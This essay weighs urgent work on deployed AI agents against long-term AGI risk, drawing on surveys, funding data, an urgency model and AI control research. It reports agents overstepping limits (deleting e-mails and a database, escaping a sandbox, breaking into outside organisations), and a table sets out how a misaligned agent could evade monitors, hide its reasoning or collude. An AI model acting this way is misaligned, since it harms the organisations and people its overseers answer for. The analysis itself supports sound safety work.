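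Grant totals also leave out what companies spend on their own agents. A company that might lose $41,800 to a wrong payment has a reason to buy better controls, whereas hardly any customer will pay to reduce the chance that humanity loses control of AI. Donors may support long-term work partly because businesses won't. Without a reliable total for corporate spending on safeguards, grant totals can't show which kind of work gets more money overall.

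### What firms say about their controls

Much of the evidence about firms comes from surveys, because developers publish little about how safe their agents are. For its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* report, Deloitte, which sells advice on AI, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes. Only 21% said their organisation had mature governance for agents, which would include clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails. Yet 74% expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027.

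*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked to choose their two main controls, only a quarter picked explicit limits on what an agent may do, the least popular option. The article's commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, a company that sells software for containing attacks.

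Companies that sell advice or security products benefit when their customers feel unprepared. They can get alarming survey results without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask. In the survey that Zorz reports, 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, which sounds reassuring, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Three in four organisations had encountered at least one AI-related security issue "or warning sign", but only about a quarter reported any one of the more specific problems, such as an agent getting into data it shouldn't have seen.

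Deloitte's 21% has a similar weakness, because "mature" can mean different things to a bank and to a small software firm. Respondents may also want a bigger budget for controls. The general picture is still believable because it agrees with the records of Claude Code users, many of whom let some commands run without approval. The surveys are good evidence that many firms have weak controls, but they don't reliably measure how many.

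### Does one concern crowd out the other?

Critics of the focus on existential risk make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. It holds that talent, money and attention are limited, and that concentrating on unlikely catastrophes takes them away from harms that are already happening, often to marginalised people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. One version goes like this:

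1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. If so, the discussion distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. So discussion of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today.

The first step may be wrong about the cause, because ChatGPT could have brought in the investment, which could then have made more people worry about existential risk. The second step doesn't necessarily follow either, since a fast-growing industry also draws more scrutiny of its present faults. To show crowding out, a critic would need evidence that someone with limited time or money moved it from one concern to the other, or would otherwise have spent it on the other. That may be true of only some groups.

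There is direct evidence against the claim that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated, for example, how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome.

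The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18. In the second, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which included 4,800 people.

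Reading a few headlines in one sitting is a weak substitute for years of news coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give every risk a high score, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation an open question. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

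Safety research has mostly grown alongside ethics research. While safety's share of conference papers rose about thirteenfold, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. These counts can't rule out that ethics would have grown faster if safety had not grown. But Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, which suggests that the two fields draw mostly on different people, though new students could still be choosing one over the other.

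A better-supported complaint is that research on models leaves too little room for research on how people use them. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, but their counts can't show how much each contributes. Commercial incentives seem enough to explain much of the gap. Two problems would remain even if nobody worried about AGI. Companies have an obvious reason not to publicise their products' failures, and outside researchers rarely get records from deployed systems, so they study the models they can access.

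Funders have put far more new money into long-term concerns, but there is little sign that they took it from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving says it is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare. The ten foundations behind the $500 million pledge are mostly different donors, and they made the pledge while AI safety funding was already rising. The two areas more plausibly compete for staff than for money. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to offer higher salaries to attract top talent, and a small group that studies how agents fail in ordinary businesses may be unable to match those salaries.

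Firms that deploy agents have a more ordinary reason for weak controls. The Illumio executive told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful". A finance director who puts off restricting the invoice agent for that reason would do so regardless of how much attention AGI risk receives.

Developers' priorities are more open to the criticism. Silva notes that their published safety frameworks mostly set limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The only frameworks Silva names as also covering discrimination are NVIDIA's and Cohere's. But many of the tools developers build to contain dangerous models, such as sandboxes and monitors, are also useful for agents in everyday work.

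Lawmakers' attention is the hardest to judge. They have little time for any one subject, and some of them argue that long-term risk is a distraction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called fears about threats to human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risk were related to existential risk. Yet President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

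The laws passed since then are mixed too. The EU's AI Act covers both high-risk uses and the most powerful models. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois rely heavily on developers' own safety frameworks, so they share the frameworks' focus on catastrophe. Long-term concerns have therefore influenced what some laws cover, but this doesn't yet show crowding out, which would require evidence that legislators would otherwise have regulated companies that deploy agents.

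## Urgency: which problems cannot wait

Counting papers and grants shows how people divide their attention, but not which problems are most urgent. A problem's urgency is the extra harm that results from starting work on it later, for instance next year instead of now. This differs from severity, which is how much harm the problem does if it occurs, and from likelihood, which is the chance that it occurs. An asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 200 years would be both severe and certain, but waiting a year to prepare for it would probably do no extra harm. A dripping tap is a minor problem, but it wastes water every day until someone fixes it.

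### A leak and a dam

Suppose a town has two problems and can start work on one this year and the other next year. Problem A is a leaking water main that costs 10 units a year until someone fixes it. Problem B is an old dam with a 5% chance of failing eight years from now, which would cost 1,000 units. Strengthening the dam takes six years.

The expected loss from a dam failure is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, five times what the town loses to the leak in a year. The town should still start with the leak, because leaving it for a year would lose 10 units, while the dam work can wait two years and still finish in time. After that, the dam work would finish too late, and the delay would add all 50 units of expected loss at once.

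This changes if the town is unsure of the dates. Suppose the dam, if it fails, is equally likely to fail in six years or in ten. The average is still eight years, but there is now an even chance that the town has to start immediately. A year's delay therefore carries an expected loss of 0.5 × 50 = 25 units, which is more than the loss from the leak. Not knowing how long the work will take can have the same effect.

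| When the dam might fail | How long the work takes | Last useful time to start | Expected cost of leaving the dam for a year | Start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 8 years | 6 years | In 2 years | 0 | The leak |
| In 6 or 10 years | 6 years | Now, or in 4 years | 25 | The dam |
| In 8 years | 4 or 8 years | Now, or in 4 years | 25 | The dam |
| In 4 or 12 years | 6 years | Already past, or in 6 years | 0 | The leak |

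If the range of possible dates is wider still, the leak comes first again. If the dam fails in four years, a six-year project can't save it, and if it fails in twelve, the town has plenty of time. The town would do better to look for a smaller repair that takes two or three years.

With these figures, the dam should come first if there is more than a one in five chance that next year will be too late to start, since 0.2 × 50 = 10. The town therefore needs to know whether it can rule out being nearly out of time, rather than when the dam will fail. It may also want to give the dam extra weight, because a loss of 1,000 units could ruin the town, while a certain loss of 50 would not.

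*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, and less in their values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

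### The case for deployed agents first

The argument for starting with the agents already in use goes roughly like this:

1. Deployed agents already do harm, so every year of delay has a cost.
2. People can measure this harm and check whether a remedy works.
3. Remedies exist, such as narrower permissions.
4. Catastrophic harm from future AI is speculative, and people will have chances to respond if signs of it appear.
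5. So work on deployed agents should come first.

The best-known view of this kind comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Their core claim, set out in a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so most of the effort should go into deployment. Their concerns extend well beyond agent errors, such as paying the wrong invoice, to job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power.

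Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero once people know more. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a catastrophe by acting against its developer's or user's intent, is speculative in this sense. That uncertainty is a reason to investigate the risk, as astronomers did with the asteroid, but it doesn't show that the investigation can wait.

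They also argue that an AI system has to prove itself on small tasks before anyone trusts it with large ones. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important. But the surveys in the previous section suggest that organisations are not always that careful, and Summer Yue's agent had proved itself on a small task before it deleted her e-mails.

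The harm from deployed AI is visible but hard to measure. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, cites an OECD monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. These counts depend on what journalists choose to cover, so we can't use them to tell how often AI does harm or whether a remedy has reduced it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about incident databases.

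A more basic difficulty is that the argument shows that neglecting deployed agents does harm, but not that neglecting long-term risk is harmless. The town lost 10 units a year to the leak in every row of the table, yet the dam sometimes had to come first. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

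Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can prepare for harm without predicting it. They call this resilience, the capacity to limit damage whatever its cause. Many of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help whichever forecast turns out to be right.

Narayanan and Kapoor developed this answer in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published before the break-ins of summer 2026. The piece responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary measures, including keeping some products off the market. They agree that attackers can use a new ability immediately, without the slow changes an ordinary business has to make. But they estimate that restricting the most advanced models would gain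 only a few months, because freely downloadable models soon catch up. They would rather put the effort into defending schools, hospitals and power grids.

This is a good reply for attacks by people, since a better-defended hospital is safer whether or not the attacker uses AI. But a country can't rebuild its power grid's defences in a few months, so the work has to start before the attacks come. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore proposing different early preparations, not a reason to wait. Whether those preparations would also work against a misaligned AI depends on how well people can control a system more capable than today's.

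### The case for long-term risk first

People who would start with long-term risk can argue as follows:

1. AGI could do harm that nobody can reverse.
2. People can't wait to observe an irreversible harm before preventing it.
3. Preparation takes years, and AGI may arrive soon.
4. Firms already have reason to fix everyday failures, because they lose money from them.
5. So public and charitable effort should go to long-term risk first.

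In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give Google DeepMind's reasons for not waiting. For most risks of a new technology, they recommend "observe and mitigate", which means releasing the technology in stages, watching for problems and tightening the rules where problems appear. They warn that premature rules can backfire, and cite the US airline industry, where deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

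Shah and colleagues think this strategy fails for severe harm, meaning an incident bad enough to significantly harm humanity, because even the first case would do too much damage to wait for and learn from. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by calculation, since a test could have caused it. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. Their paper covers only severe risks, but they don't argue that ordinary ones matter less.

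Measures chosen before the evidence is clear may turn out to be useless or harmful, a problem Shah and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. As a compromise, they work now on dangers from abilities they can foresee and postpone more speculative ones, such as those of a superintelligence far beyond human ability. This assumes that AI won't suddenly become much more capable without a matching increase in computing power and research effort, so that signs of the postponed dangers will appear before the dangers do. But they also find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research. In that case, even smooth progress could leave very little time between the first sign of a danger and the danger itself.

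The claim that AI could do irreversible harm often rests on an argument about power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and profitable to build very capable agents, and much easier to build attractive but misaligned ones than aligned ones. He argues that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, and that this power-seeking will grow until humanity permanently loses control, which would be a catastrophe.

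Carlsmith's argument depends on an idea called instrumental convergence, which is roughly that power is useful for almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will want it. Thorstad breaks this into claims of increasing strength:

- Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

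Carlsmith's conclusion requires that AI agents would seek power even if doing so caused humanity's downfall, but the usual reasoning mainly supports the weaker claim that power would help them achieve their goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that an AI is misaligned isn't enough to establish the stronger claim, since an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that AI agents will care so little about people that they would accept humanity's downfall to gain power.

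He also doubts that advanced AI would follow instructions as crudely as the famous thought experiments suggest. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence about how an agent would act. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could also list the rules it had broken. But deleting a database is far from trying to take over the world, and Thorstad is right that no known example of misaligned goals comes close to what Carlsmith's argument requires.

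Thorstad shows that the leading arguments are incomplete, but not that the risk is zero. In the town's case, once the last useful time to start on the dam arrives, waiting is expected to do more harm than a year of the leak unless the chance of failure is below 1%, since 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Doubts about power-seeking would therefore have to be very strong to justify missing that date. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using any such percentage for AI. They argue that estimates vary by orders of magnitude because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. If they are right, nobody can use a small estimate to dismiss the risk either.

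A clearer weakness in the claim that firms will fix everyday failures by themselves is that they have much less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries that neglected safety while other people were harmed, including clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. Regulation ended these races to the bottom by making the firms pay for the harm. They contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, everyone knows whose car it was. Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. It is hard to prove which social media product harmed someone, so those companies have felt less pressure.

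AI agents can harm both the organisations that use them and outsiders. If the invoice agent overpays a supplier, the company loses money and will want to know why. But if it wrongly reports a small supplier to a credit agency for failing to deliver, the supplier may lose a loan without ever learning the reason, and the company loses nothing. The organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into in 2026 were also outsiders, and had not agreed to take part in any test.

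Courts can make firms compensate outsiders, but nobody could compensate humanity for losing control of its future. That is an argument for putting long-term risk first, but it also makes liability law urgent, because without it firms have little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Public and charitable money can therefore usefully go both to harms that firms ignore because outsiders bear them and to irreversible harms that no court could put right.

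### The case that they are one problem

Perhaps nobody has to choose, because misbehaving agents today and dangerous AI in the future are the same problem at different levels of capability:

1. Agents already exceed their authority and get around controls, which is what people fear from far more capable AI.
2. The same measures, such as restricted access and monitoring, reduce the danger at every level.
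3. Using these measures now shows which ones work before the stakes rise.
4. So people should judge each measure by how much harm it prevents, not by whether it belongs to present or future AI.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, from biased decisions to large-scale terrorism, and should weigh every project on its merits. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents from summer 2026 at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale that also includes far worse outcomes. Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that all companies should rethink how they secure their agents.

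Work by people who worry mainly about AGI also supports the claim about shared measures. Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to train a model with the right goals. The second, in case that fails, is to treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, using access control, sandboxes, logs and monitoring. A company could use the same measures for its invoice agent.

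But the two situations differ in whether the agent is working against the people who use it. Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes, in which an AI does harm without knowing it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly does something its developer didn't intend. They expect testing and other standard safety engineering to work about as well against mistakes as against human error. Misalignment is harder to handle because the AI is then an adversary that looks for gaps the tests missed.

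Take the invoice agent's 1,000 correct payments, which are good evidence of a low error rate only if errors are random. An agent that wanted to steal could pay 1,000 small invoices correctly and wait for a large one, so its clean record would mean almost nothing. Other measures depend less on the agent's intentions:

| Measure | What it assumes | Against a far more capable agent that works against the company |
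|---|---|---|
| The bank's $500 limit | The agent can't raise the limit or find another way to pay | Still useful, but the agent might find a software flaw or persuade an employee to raise the limit |
| Backups outside the agent's reach | Someone notices the damage while a good copy exists | Still useful, unless the agent can hide the damage for months |
| The clerk's approval | The clerk can tell what an action will do | Weaker, because the agent can make a harmful action look routine |
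| Reading the model's reasoning | The model writes down what matters | Unreliable, because the agent can leave its real plan out |
| A second model as monitor | The monitor reports what it finds | Useful only if the two models don't collude |
| A clean track record | Failures are random | Almost worthless |

Measures outside the model, which have to work whatever the model intends, carry over best. Even these have limits, since OpenAI's models have already escaped from a sandbox. Measures that interpret the agent's behaviour carry over badly. One of them, reading the agent's written reasoning, is already becoming less reliable.

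A company can test whether its safeguards depend on an agent's good intentions. Testers instruct or train a model to attempt harm and see how far it gets, which Shah and colleagues call a control evaluation. For example, the company could take a copy of its invoice agent that can't make real payments and tell it to get $10,000 to an outside account by any means it can find. If the safeguards stop the copy, they don't depend on its good intentions. The result applies only to agents of similar ability, so the company would have to repeat the test with each new model.

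Containment alone is also not enough for long-term safety. Shah and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. A sandbox can stop a misaligned model from attacking other systems, but it can't make the model do honest research, and people may not be able to detect sabotage in new research. Developers therefore also need to work on the model's goals, and better permissions for invoice agents won't replace that work.

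Some measures that reduce one danger may increase the other. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful models widely available, so that defenders can use them and no small group controls them. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one is possible. Restricting powerful models to a small group has the opposite effects.

The experts still disagree mainly about how well today's controls will work on more advanced AI. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman. All five agreed that people should "treat every AI system as possibly misaligned" and give no system enough power to cause a catastrophe. But the *AI 2027* writers expect controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they consider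 solving alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their own newsletter that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

The one-problem view is therefore right about many measures. A firm that gives its agents narrow credentials, keeps logs they can't change and practises shutting them down is also learning how to contain more dangerous systems. But the view is wrong if it means that good practice with today's agents will ensure long-term safety.

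### Ranking risks without knowing the date

The World Internet Conference report ranks risks by urgency and potential consequences. It judges urgency by how much harm is already occurring, how fast it could spread and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. Applied to AI agents, the scheme might look like this:

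| Urgency | Consequences | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Mostly local | Fraudsters find a hidden instruction that fools one company's agent and try it on others | Respond quickly and warn other companies |
| Lower | Widespread and gradual | Firms stop training people who could check an agent's work | Monitor for years and adjust |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | A developer plans to release a model that can break into power grids | Test before release, delay if necessary and keep a way to shut it down |
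| Lower | Local and easy to correct | An agent leaves a column out of its weekly report | Routine checks |

The scheme is useful because it matches each kind of risk to a response instead of producing a single list. It has no numerical thresholds, so two people can classify the same risk differently. It could also lead people to make the serious mistake of only monitoring a problem like the dam, which does no damage now and won't fail for eight years, but whose repairs must start within two. To avoid this, people should count the time left until the last date when starting work would still help, not until the harm itself. The report does call for safeguards before the deployment of AI that might lead to superintelligence.

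*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) considers how governments should act without knowing when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Language models drafted most of the paper for the research organisation RAND, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. Prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

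This range is like that of the dam, which might fail in 4 or 12 years. A six-year programme that began in December 2026 would finish in late 2032. That would be too late if AGI arrived in 2030, and more than a decade early if it arrived in 2047. Sarma and colleagues accept that many preparations might not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and prioritise whatever they can do quickly.

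Sarma and colleagues weigh two possible errors. If governments prepare too little, companies could deploy dangerous AI without safeguards. If governments prepare too much, they take money from present problems, and their rules may favour large companies and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people could use the fear of catastrophe to justify almost any spending.

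They propose starting with investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as government experts who can evaluate AI systems and track what they can do. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, so governments should state that assumption and review it. The right moment to act also differs by subject. A model that could help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. Help for workers who lose their jobs can wait until the effects on employment are measurable, but governments have to build the system to deliver it before then.

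RAND's advice on warning signs is less consistent. The report's summary recommends concrete triggers for rethinking long forecasts, such as AI completing several-week software projects or automating more than half of AI research. A later chapter warns against treating such indicators as tripwires, because AI has passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy. Governments can follow both pieces of advice by committing in advance to a review rather than to a particular response. A review is a small commitment, so there is less reason to argue about whether AI has met a trigger.

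Narrower permissions, limits that an agent can't change, reliable logs and incident reports can't wait. They reduce harm that is happening now, and a company can often introduce them within weeks. They are also among the measures most likely to remain useful as AI becomes more capable. Yet the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for controlling permissions and deployment, or for reporting incidents and near misses.

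Research on alignment and on overseeing models whose reasoning people can't read is also urgent, but for a different reason. It may take years, and nobody can rule out that time is short. A company that restricts its agents' credentials takes nobody away from this research, because the two jobs need different people. Detailed rules for a superintelligence can probably wait, because they would depend on abilities that nobody has seen.

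### What would change their minds

In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view will have failed if, within a decade, someone develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself by doing AI research. An impressive new model alone would not persuade them, because their forecast is about how slowly society adopts AI, not how slowly AI improves.

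Shah and colleagues name two developments that would undermine their plan. First, progress with current methods could slow drastically before AI becomes dangerous. Much of their research would then be irrelevant, but most of the danger it addresses would also be gone. Second, a new kind of AI could replace today's, and they would have to rethink the plan from the beginning.

When the *AI 2027* team published their scenario in April 2025, their median dates for AI that can match top human experts at virtually everything were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025 they had moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033. They might trust AI with important decisions once someone has rigorously shown that it is aligned or under adequate control.

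Thorstad asks for a better argument, but an experiment might also persuade him. By his standard, it would have to show a capable modern model, not a simple game-playing program, sacrificing people's interests on a large scale to gain power. The one-problem view would lose support if control evaluations showed that limits that contain one generation of models suddenly fail to contain the next.

Much of this evidence could come too late. If AI that can do nearly everything arrives within a decade, that will settle the argument with Narayanan and Kapoor but leave no time to prepare. They are therefore turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing agents, into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They have also agreed to work with the *AI 2027* team on measurements that would show which group is right well before the outcome is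 obvious.
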